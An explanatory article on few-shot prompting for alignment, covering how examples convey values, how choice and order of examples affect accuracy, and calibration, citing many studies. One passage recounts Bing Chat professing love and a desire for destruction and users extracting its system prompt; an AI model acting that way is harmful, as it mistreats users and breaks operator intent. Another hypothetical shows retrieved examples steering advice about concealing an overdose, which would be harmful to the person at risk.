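# Few-shot prompting for alignment: example choice, example order, and the limits of prompts in conveying values

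## What does it mean to align a model with examples in a prompt?

Few-shot prompting for alignment steers a language model by putting a few examples of good behaviour in its prompt, without retraining it. For example, an operator might put four requests, each with a good answer, before the user's request, and the model's reply then tends to follow their pattern. Researchers use the broader term in-context alignment for any attempt to make a model behave as intended through its prompt alone, whether with examples, written rules or both.

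*The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) divides alignment into a normative part, choosing norms that people with different moral views could accept, and a technical part, finding ways to make a model's outputs fit those norms. It defines the problem in terms of behaviour, which leaves open whether a language model could hold values of its own. Prompting belongs to the technical part, because whoever writes the prompt has already chosen a norm and is trying to convey it. Researchers disagree about whether a few examples can convey an ethical norm as well as training can.

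### How a language model uses its prompt

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text, compare each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine the model's output, and large models have billions of them. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

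Base models hold a great deal of knowledge but make poor assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly supplied George W. Bush, then drifted through other topics, including plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. It is an instruction-tuned model, which means a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures of a base model given a question: it repeats the question, adds questions of its own, supplies background, or answers in a form people dislike. These are all reasonable ways to continue text, which is all the base model was trained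 to do.

Examples offer another way to get a usable answer out of a base model. Millière's illustration is a prompt with two English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a third English sentence with nothing after it. The likeliest continuation is now a French sentence. In general the prompt has the form

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (x_K, y_K), x

where each x is an input, each y is the desired response, and K is the number of examples (many papers call them "demonstrations"). Without examples, the model draws its answer from the probabilities p(y | x). With them, it draws from p(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x). The weights that define p are the same in both cases, and the only change is in the text behind the bar. This adaptation to the prompt, with the weights frozen, is in-context learning. It leaves no trace: take the examples away and the next answer comes out as if they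 had never been there. It also has a size limit, the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Examples, instructions and the conversation itself all have to share that space.

"Learning" may be too strong a word for some of this. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) deliberately used terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pre-training. This matters for values because, if the model mostly recognises tasks, examples of frank advice work by pointing to a kind of frank adviser already common in the training text. A kind of frankness rare in that text would be much harder to convey.

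### Examples, instructions and training

A company that wants its assistant to be frank can show the model some frank answers, tell it to "be frank, even when the news is bad", or train it on data that rewards frankness.

A written instruction is short and names the task, but it can leave a lot unspecified. Brown and colleagues mention the request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves the table's format and contents unclear. One sample table would clear up most of that. Operators usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation to guide the model's behaviour throughout. Millière describes a well-known case from 2023, when a New York Times journalist published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing Chat professed love for him and a desire for destruction. Microsoft then added instructions to the system prompt. The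 version that users later extracted included a ban on accusatory or impolite replies. Millière judges that the chatbot's behaviour became much more acceptable, and the change needed no new training.

Models seem to process examples and instructions somewhat differently, though both are only text in a prompt. Davidson (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied function vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract while a model processes a task and can then insert to make the model perform that task without the original prompt. Vectors from examples and vectors from short instructions both raised accuracy, but they drew on only partly overlapping components of the model. Davidson reads this as support for using examples and instructions together. It is also a reason not to assume that research on conveying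 values through written instructions applies to examples. Davidson measured accuracy on tasks, so extending the result to moral conduct is a guess, though a fairly natural one.

Training changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take requests paired with good answers and adjust the weights token by token to make those answers more probable. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two whole responses, and the update makes responses like the better one more likely and responses like the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training shifts the weights towards those that score well. The score may come from an automatic check, such as a test that a computer program must pass, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning with such a reward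 model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, sums up what these stages teach as form, taste and judgment.

These methods also differ in how many of the model's parameters they change. A prompt changes none of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined ten models and found that reinforcement learning and preference methods changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changes far more, leaving about 5% to 15% unchanged according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025). Even a small share of a large model is many parameters, and the changes made in training persist in every later conversation.

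Supervised fine-tuning and few-shot prompting can use the same pairs of requests and good answers. Fine-tuning uses them to update the model's weights, while few-shot prompting puts them in the context window.

### From trivia questions to good conduct

Few-shot prompting became widely known with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a model separately for each task, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how well a large enough model could perform without fine-tuning. They tested GPT-3 in three conditions: zero-shot, with only an instruction; one-shot, with one example added; and few-shot, with as many examples as would fit in the 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100.

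On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot condition. The examples helped, but the model reached most of that accuracy without them. Across tasks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as models grew, which suggested that larger models make better use of the prompt. Brown and colleagues also reported that few-shot results sometimes rivalled those of fine-tuned models but often fell well short, and that even the largest model struggled with some tasks that require judging whether one sentence follows from another.

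TriviaQA questions have right answers, but a year later *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, used examples in a prompt to guide a model's conduct. The team wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and their first attempt was a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 fictional conversations between a person and an exemplary assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it in a fairly ad hoc way.

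The GitHub user jareddk posted the full text of the prompt in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. Its opening paragraph describes an assistant that is polite, honest, emotionally aware and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and that does not let caution get too much in the way of being useful. Fourteen conversations follow. In one, a person asks whether to salt pasta water. In another, a person asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, and the assistant warns that its memory is hazy, says what it remembers, and suggests checking the facts. In a third, a job applicant presses for reassurance about a message from an employer; the assistant calls the message a positive sign but will not promise that the news is good. Nobody asks for help with anything dangerous, so the prompt has no example of refusing such a request, and it illustrates harmlessness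 less directly than helpfulness or honesty.

Askell and colleagues found that the benefits of modest interventions like this one grew with model size, carried over to a variety of alignment tests, and did not damage the performance of large models. A version with only one conversation did worse than the full set, which is decent evidence that the conversations mattered. But the prompt combines a written description with examples, so its overall effect can't be attributed to the examples alone. The prompt also took up about 6,100 tokens of an 8,192-token context window, at the common rate of about 750 words to 1,000 tokens, which left roughly a quarter of the window for the actual conversation.

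Askell and colleagues treated prompting as a simple baseline, and in the same paper they trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a technique they called context distillation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues then collected human choices between pairs of responses and used them to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. This kind of training became the standard way to produce a well-behaved assistant, and prompts became secondary. Interest in using examples instead of training revived in 2023, when Lin and colleagues reported that base models given a system prompt and as few as three examples could rival trained assistants on the team's tests.

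### A prompt of four exchanges

The mechanics are easier to follow in a much smaller prompt, such as the invented one below. It is meant to get an assistant to give people bad news frankly, and it consists of four short exchanges with no instructions.

1. A draft. Someone pastes in a short story that is due at a competition in five days, and wonders whether it is ready. The assistant replies: "Not yet. The story really begins on page three. Cut the first two pages and it will be much stronger."
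2. A plan. Someone intends to sign the lease on a café next week and wants an opinion. The assistant replies: "I wouldn't sign. At that rent you need 300 customers a day, and you counted 90 people passing. Negotiate the rent or look at another street."
3. A budget. Someone sends a household budget for the coming year and hopes it has room for a new car. The assistant replies: "It doesn't. You would run out of money in August. A used car at half the price would fit."
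4. A job application. Someone shares a cover letter for a post that closes on Friday. The assistant replies: "This letter is weak. It repeats your CV and barely mentions the job. Rewrite it around the one project that matches the advert."

The user's real request comes fifth, and the model continues from there. In the notation above, K is 4, the story with its question is x₁, and the reply about page three is y₁. Each reply opens with the bad news, gives a reason and proposes a next step. In each example, the person can still act on the reply, because the story hasn't been sent, the lease hasn't been signed, the money hasn't been spent and the post is still open.

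### Behaviour without an answer key

Such frankness is value-laden behaviour, meaning that its correctness depends on weighing moral considerations, so there is often no agreed correct answer. The reply about the short story is harder to judge than a French translation or a trivia answer, which can be plainly wrong. It gives more weight to the writer's chance to improve the story than to their disappointment, and a kind, sensible person might have softened it or started with what worked. Askell and colleagues conceded that their criteria were somewhat subjective and noted that honesty can hurt people's feelings.

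Hardly anyone thinks an assistant should help plan a bank robbery, but decent people disagree about how it should answer many ordinary requests, and whoever writes the examples has to choose. In one conversation of the 2021 prompt, a person asks whether women should stay home and be housewives. The assistant declines to give a "right answer" to a moral question on which cultures disagree and offers to lay out the positions. When the person insists, it cites the United Nations' statement that women are entitled to equal enjoyment of human rights. Another writer might have had the assistant answer flatly that women should do as they choose, or might have left out the United Nations. The model receives the writers' view of when an assistant should hold back, but the example doesn't include their reasons for it.

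Testing runs into the same difficulty, because people have to judge the answers without an answer key. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and they mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. A good score therefore means that a model's answers pleased those particular judges. That is useful to know, but it differs from a score of 71.2% on TriviaQA, which is measured against an answer key. Two studies with different judges could rank the same pair of prompts in opposite orders without either being wrong.

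## How much does the choice of examples matter?

Most research on choosing examples uses tasks with known correct answers. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), Liu, Shen and colleagues had GPT-3 label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using five random draws of examples. Accuracy was 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%. The model and the task stayed the same, but accuracy differed by as much as 8.9 percentage points between draws. Selection sensitivity is how much results vary when other examples replace the ones in the prompt.

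### Random draws, similarity and coverage

The simplest method is to draw K examples at random from a pool of solved cases. Researchers use it as a baseline because it takes no effort and favours no kind of case. But small samples are often lopsided. If half the reviews in a pool are positive and half are negative, four random draws will all have the same label one time in eight, and the prompt will show only one of the two possible answers.

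Liu and colleagues proposed choosing new examples for each query, by similarity:

1. An encoder, which is a smaller network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector, converts every input in the pool. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The same encoder converts the query.
3. The software compares the query's vector u with each example's vector v, usually by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). This equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
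4. The k examples with the highest scores go into the prompt with their answers, followed by the query.

On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 46.0% with the ten examples nearest to each question and 31.0% with the ten farthest. On the full test, with 64 examples per prompt, using neighbours found by the best encoder instead of random examples raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.6%. Some of this gain came from neighbours that contained the answer. For example, a question about which garden the Mughal Gardens in Delhi were modelled on had a near-duplicate that mentioned the Persian style. Other neighbours made the question clearer. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered the Library of Congress with random examples, but named Melvil Dewey with neighbours about who originated things.

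Choosing the examples most similar to the input can also do worse than choosing them at random. On TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues got 59.2% with random examples, 57.5% with examples chosen by a general-purpose encoder, and 62.4% with examples chosen by an encoder trained to compare sentences. In *Delta-KNN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to detect Alzheimer's disease from people's spoken descriptions of a picture. With four examples, accuracy was 70.1% when the examples were the most similar ones and 75.7% when they were random. The random result varied by about four points between runs, so the gap is not large, but similarity also did slightly worse on a second dataset. Everyone was describing the same sort of scene, which probably made wording a poor guide to who was ill.

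Li and colleagues' alternative is to measure how much each example helps. For every pair of cases i and j in the training set, they computed

δ(i, j) = P(correct answer for j, with i as an example) − P(correct answer for j, with no example).

For a new query, the method finds the most similar training cases and picks the examples that helped most on those. This raised accuracy to 80.5%, but it requires a known answer for each case and a run of the model for every ordered pair of cases, or 9,900 runs for a pool of 100. The model also wrongly flagged far fewer healthy people than it did with random examples, but it caught only 71% of patients, down from 93%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error is worse, and accuracy counts both equally.

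Another drawback of similarity search is that the top k may be near-copies of one another. Coverage methods try to spread the examples out. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) starts with the example closest to the query q, then repeatedly adds the candidate c with the highest value of

λ · sim(c, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(c, s),

where s ranges over the examples already chosen and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against variety. Too low a λ fills the prompt with examples that have little to do with the query. And because "sim" still compares texts, the method spreads the examples over subjects and phrasings, which may not spread them over the different judgments a user could need.

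Careful selection of examples seems to matter most for models that need examples to do well. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared MMR and two other diversity methods with similarity search and random draws, using eight worked examples per prompt on two sets of maths problems. For recent instruction-tuned models, almost every method did about as well as a prompt with no examples, or worse. When a method did better, the gain was often around 0.2 points, which is probably noise. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, improved a lot with examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern in reasoning from generalisations that allow exceptions. Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by 25 points but lowered that of the stronger Claude 3 Opus by 7.

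### What examples supply besides correct answers

It is natural to assume that examples work because their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by making the answers random. They took six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, including sentiment, hate speech and paraphrase detection. Each prompt had 16 examples, drawn at random. The team compared prompts with no examples, prompts with correct labels, and prompts in which a random choice from the possible labels replaced each correct one. (The two largest models, for reasons of cost, got only six of the datasets.)

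Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models often kept most of the benefit of the examples even when every label was wrong. Under that condition, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of its gain on multiple-choice questions, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

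Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples to see what the models did depend on:

- Topic and style of the input: replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups.
- Range of possible answers: replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly.
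- Format: giving only the inputs or only the labels, without pairing them, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

The likely explanation is that the models could already distinguish praise from complaint, and the prompt mainly identified the task and showed what an answer should look like. That supports the idea that models recognise tasks from pre-training more than they learn new ones from a prompt. But some results differed sharply from the averages. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points, and Min and colleagues cite later work in which reversed labels substantially worsened classification. They didn't test free-form writing. They suspected that correct answers might matter little there too, but their results don't show that bad advice in the examples would be harmless.

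Cheng and colleagues found a case where examples supplied only format. Common scoring software for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, takes the last number in a model's response as its answer. Without examples, the models tended to put the answer in a marked box, and the software misread it. Examples raised the scores, apparently by showing the models how to end their answers. Once the team corrected the scoring, prompts without examples did best. Similarly, four frank replies in a prompt might make an assistant brief and direct without improving its judgment of when bad news is warranted.

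### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Even examples with correct answers can do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the inputs of the examples and updated the answers where needed to keep them correct. For film reviews, they reversed the sentiment with a small edit, so that "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", and changed the label to negative. They added distracting facts to logic puzzles and shuffled the premises, and they added irrelevant numbers to maths problems. They edited none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the examples, and in the main tests they left the queries unedited.

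The models were open-weight and instruction-tuned, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with sizes from 2 to 72 billion parameters. The maths test used only Llama 2. With every example edited, the results compare with those for unedited examples as follows:

| Task | Examples per prompt | Models that lost accuracy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 32 | 13 of 15 | 43.1 points (Llama 2 7B) |
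| Logic, easy | 8 | 4 of 12 | 0.8 points (Qwen3.5 9B) |
| Logic, medium | 8 | 11 of 12 | 5.9 points (Gemma 4 2B) |
| Logic, hard | 8 | 10 of 12 | 6.9 points (Qwen2.5 14B) |
| Maths, simple | 16 | 2 of 3 | 9.4 points (Llama 2 7B) |
| Maths, complex | 16 | 1 of 3 | 22.3 points (Llama 2 7B) |

Twelve of the 15 models did worse on sentiment with the edited examples than with no examples. Llama 2 7B fell from 100.0% to 56.9%, although it scored 96.4% with none. Larger models were much steadier. Llama 3.1 70B lost nothing, and Gemma 4 31B lost 0.1 points. The proportion of edited examples also mattered. When a quarter of them were edited, no model lost more than 1.5 points on sentiment, so a few odd examples in a long prompt may do little harm.

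Two further tests help explain the losses. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama 2 7B fell only to 85.6%, so the edited reviews did more damage than irrelevant text. In the second test, which used edited queries, Llama 2 7B scored 48.0% with unedited examples and 88.7% with edited ones. Correct examples helped the model when they resembled the query but otherwise misled it. Resemblance doesn't explain everything, because the smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models did worse on edited queries as the share of edited examples grew.

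Qiu and colleagues define an example's usefulness as how much adding it to the prompt lowers the error rate. Whether an example is correct depends only on the example, but its usefulness also depends on the query, the model and the rest of the prompt. Someone who checks examples one at a time can therefore approve every one and still end up with a bad set.

### Do reasoning models still benefit?

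Developers train reasoning models, often by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on one such model, states without giving figures that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". DeepSeek advised users to describe the problem and the output format without examples.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Qwen3 family and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each problem, they retrieved the most relevant worked solutions from a collection of 114,000 to use as examples. On a 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4–8%.

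Part of the trouble was that the model copied from the examples. In one case, the example used the digits 1 to 8 to make two numbers as close together as possible. The new problem used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22, and the model reused the example's trick of splitting the digits into two groups with equal sums. Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model compare the two problems, write down any strategy worth reusing, and then solve the new problem with the example removed. Combined with an extra round of self-correction, this raised one model's competition score to 12 points above its score without examples. So the examples contained something useful, but the model used it badly when the full solution was still in the prompt.

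Later tests had mixed results. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning under altered rules, an updated DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% when the prompt included examples. But in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the original model improved from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30 when rating product reviews on a five-level scale. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples helped in most text-classification settings, with larger gains on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. Qwen3 8B often gained more than 10%, though it lost about 4 points on sorting questions by type.

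These results would be consistent if examples mostly help with conventions. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, but the line between a three-star and a four-star review depends on the people who drew it, and examples can show where it is. Deciding how frank to be is more like rating reviews, so examples of conduct may still be worth giving to reasoning models. This is an extrapolation from older models, and these results don't establish how the strongest reasoning models of 2026 respond.

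### Similar cases that call for opposite judgments

Similarity search has a particular problem with values, because requests with similar wording can call for opposite advice. Suppose a pool of examples includes a woman whose pregnant sister wants the pregnancy kept secret from their mother, and the recommended reply is to respect the sister's wishes. A new user writes that her sister has taken an overdose and wants it kept secret from their mother. The two requests share most of their words and involve the same relatives, so the pregnancy case will rank near the top. Most people would tell the user not to keep the overdose secret, but a model that copies from close matches, as the models in Wang and colleagues' tests did, might tell her to keep quiet.

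Research on sentiment suggests a real risk that examples chosen for their similarity to a text will match its wording but not its verdict. Liu and colleagues tried labelling film reviews by a vote among their nearest neighbours and got 50.2% right, no better than chance. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, sentences edited to reverse their sentiment still had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals.

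GPT-3 still scored 92% with those same neighbours as examples, presumably because it could already recognise a bad review. It may have less existing ability to rely on when people disagree about the right answer.

A better encoder would help. When Liu and colleagues used one trained on sentiment labels, the accuracy of the neighbours' vote rose to 92.5%. To train a similar encoder for moral cases, people would have to mark which cases deserve the same answer, and they would have to agree on the norm first. Methods that score examples by results face the same obstacle. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, point out that existing selection methods all assume either candidates that can be scored or a fixed list of labels, and advice about a family secret has neither. An operator could instead pair such cases by hand, putting the pregnancy and the overdose in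 the same prompt with their opposite answers, so that the prompt at least shows that the subject alone doesn't determine the answer.

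## Why does the order of the same examples matter?

A language model's output can change a good deal when someone rearranges the same examples, even though a human reader would hardly care about the order. Order sensitivity is how much the results vary. An operator using the prompt for frank advice has to choose among 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders for its four examples: the short story, café lease, household budget and cover letter. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

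### The first large effects

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews and had it label new ones as positive or negative. They tried every order of ten different sets of four. Reordering the same examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Order mattered even with two examples. Accuracy was 88.5% when a complaint about a Disney sequel came before praise for an independent film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

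Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found much the same in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. Some of the 24 possible orders of four film reviews scored around 50%, and others over 85%. In a good order, four examples took the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 past 90%, which is comparable to models trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews. Larger models were steadier on some tasks but not all. The largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation across runs of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

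Lu and colleagues also looked for a rule for ordering examples that worked across models, but didn't find one. An order that scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 51.6% with the next size down. When they ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3, the rankings had almost no correlation (0.05). No pattern of labels, such as two positives then two negatives, or alternating labels, gave a consistent advantage across models.

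Liu and colleagues used similarity search to choose new examples for each query, and concluded that order made little difference once the examples were relevant. Lu and colleagues used a small fixed set of examples and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Recency, repetition and one-way attention

Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to two biases in GPT-3. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give whichever answer is most common in the prompt, and recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end. Reordering examples doesn't change how many have each label, so majority-label bias mainly helps explain why the choice of examples matters. Recency bias depends directly on order, and it can be the stronger of the two. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

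The same patterns appeared when GPT-3 completed factual statements, such as where a person was born. Half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although repeating was correct only about a quarter of the time. GPT-3 overused the answers from the first two examples by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16.

Recency is a partial explanation at best. If it were the full explanation, the prompt that ended with praise for the independent film should have produced a lean towards "positive", but that prompt did well. The same label patterns should also have been good or bad for every model, which Lu and colleagues did not find. They did find that most of the failing orders led models to give one label far too often, so bad orders usually seem to fail by biasing the model towards one answer, though it is hard to predict which.

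A deeper cause may be how most language models process text. Through attention, a model processing one token draws on information from others. In a causal language model, such as GPT-3 or Llama, those others can only be earlier tokens, because a mask gives every later token an attention weight of zero. In a ten-example prompt, the model therefore processes the first example with no information about the other nine, and the tenth with information about all nine before it. The user's request comes last, so the model can draw on every example when processing it, but its representation of each example already depends on that example's position.

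In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024), Xiang, Yan and colleagues compared causal models with prefix models, in which all input tokens can draw on one another. They gave each model ten examples in 20 random orders and took the majority answer to each question. Of the questions the majority got right, they measured the share that at least one order got wrong. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, the share was 58.4% for the causal Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters and 6.7% for the prefix model Flan-T5-XXL. On a broad set of exam questions, the gap was smaller, at 19.5% against 11.1%.

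Flan-T5-XXL was steady but not very accurate on the film reviews, getting 36.4% right by majority vote against the Llama model's 48.3%. Another prefix model, Flan-UL2, was both steadier and more accurate than any of the causal models, so steadiness doesn't require lower accuracy. The models also came from different families and were trained differently, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to attention.

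In a second, more direct measurement, Xiang and colleagues moved one example through the prompt while keeping the others in the same relative order, and compared the model's internal representation of the same token at each position. For a prefix model, the similarity typically stayed above 0.90. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it fell as low as about 0.55, and the representation at the first position differed most from the others.

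If the cause is in the architecture, better wording or better examples shouldn't fix it, and the evidence suggests they don't. Choosing examples by similarity made Xiang and colleagues' models slightly more accurate but left most of them about as sensitive to order. Extra training that pulled each example's representation towards the one it has in last place worked better. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the share of order-dependent answers on film reviews from 56.6% to 15.9%. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites Youn and colleagues, who could not get reliably order-independent behaviour through prompting and formatting and had to modify how the model handles position. Both remedies require changing the model, which operators who rely on prompts are trying to avoid.

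### Correcting a lean with calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no training and no extra labelled data. The idea is to measure the model's lean on an input with no content, then remove it from the real answers. Suppose the prompt contains a few labelled reviews:

1. The software puts "N/A" where the new review would go. A fair model would give each label 0.5, but this one gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3.
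2. The software then runs a real review, and the model gives "positive" 0.6 and "negative" 0.4. Taken at face value, the answer is "positive".
3. Dividing each score by the score for the empty input gives 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33.
4. Rescaling so that the two add up to 1 gives about 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative".

The answer changes from positive to negative because the model rated the review as somewhat positive, but less positive than an empty input. In effect, the threshold for "positive" has moved from 0.5 to 0.7. A different order of examples produces a different bias, so the software has to repeat the empty-input measurement whenever the prompt changes.

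The gains were sometimes very large. With four examples, calibration raised the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's average accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%, and cut the standard deviation across sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, where that model already scored 93.6%, accuracy rose by less than a point. The 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on film reviews rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the standard deviation fell only from 10.2 points to 7.8.

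Calibration corrects only a uniform bias toward one answer. If a bad order makes the model worse at telling good reviews from bad ones, dividing by a constant can't fix that. Lu and colleagues applied the method to every order of two examples with GPT-2 and found that accuracy was much higher but still varied a lot between orders.

### Order against choice

Most research on prompts has focused on which examples to use and assumed that their order matters less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Order Matters* by measuring the effects of example choice and order on the same scale. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and arranged each set in ten orders, then scored each of the 100 resulting prompts on 500 test questions.

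"The same order" needs a definition when the examples differ. The team first sorted each set alphabetically, by label and then by text for classification tasks, and then applied the same ten random rearrangements to every sorted set. Write aᵢⱼ for the accuracy of set i in order j, with M sets and P orders. Then

order sensitivity = (1/M) Σᵢ std(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ_P)

selection sensitivity = (1/P) Σⱼ std(a₁ⱼ, …, a_Mⱼ)

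r = selection sensitivity / order sensitivity,

where std is the standard deviation. The first formula holds the set fixed, measures the spread across its orders and averages over sets. The second holds the order fixed, measures the spread across sets and averages over orders. If set A scored 80% and 84% in two orders, and set B scored 82% and 86%, changing the order would move accuracy by 4 points and changing the set would move it by 2, so r would be 0.5.

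Across all models and tasks, order sensitivity averaged 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225. The ratio r averaged 1.09 for classification and 1.46 for tasks such as maths problems, where the model has to write out an answer. So choice mattered more, but for classification only slightly. In percentage points, some of the models compare as follows:

| Model | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity | r |
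|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.85 |

These swings are about two points, compared with 39 points between Zhao and colleagues' best and worst orders. Part of the difference is statistical, because the gap between the best and worst of 24 results is typically several times their standard deviation. The prompts were also longer, with 8 to 28 examples, and most of the models were newer. Some results were well above the averages, though. When Llama 3 8B sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, order sensitivity was 8.8 points and selection sensitivity was 13.2. GPT-5 Nano's order sensitivity on the same task was 6.1 points. Nano is a small member of the GPT-5 family, and the team did not test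 the full-size model, so the experiment provides little evidence about the strongest systems.

A ratio r near 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks that the set of examples and their order matter equally. Two points is ten questions out of 500, and some of that is probably chance. Chance adds to both measures, as does any effect specific to one combination of set and order, and this pulls r towards 1.

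Li, Wang and colleagues also misreport earlier work, though this doesn't affect their measurements. Their reference list gives Zhao and colleagues' paper the title of Lu and colleagues' paper, and their text attributes GPT-3's instability to over-reliance on early examples, when Zhao and colleagues reported a bias towards late ones.

Other recent work suggests that the size of the effect depends on the task. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured loss, a measure of prediction error, on classification and regression tasks, and found that its standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average. The paper describes this variation as minor but predicts that order will matter more for maths problems with worked solutions. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that on reasoning tasks the variation grew with the number of examples.

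### Searching for a good order

Where labelled data is available, the obvious remedy is to try several orders and keep the best. Li, Wang and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on as many as 1,000 labelled questions, kept the most accurate order, and scored it on the 500 test questions. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the order that did best on the test questions themselves. Tasks with written-out answers needed 64 to 100 orders to pass 95%. About 250 labelled questions worked nearly as well as 1,000, but testing 32 orders on 250 questions still takes 8,000 runs of the model.

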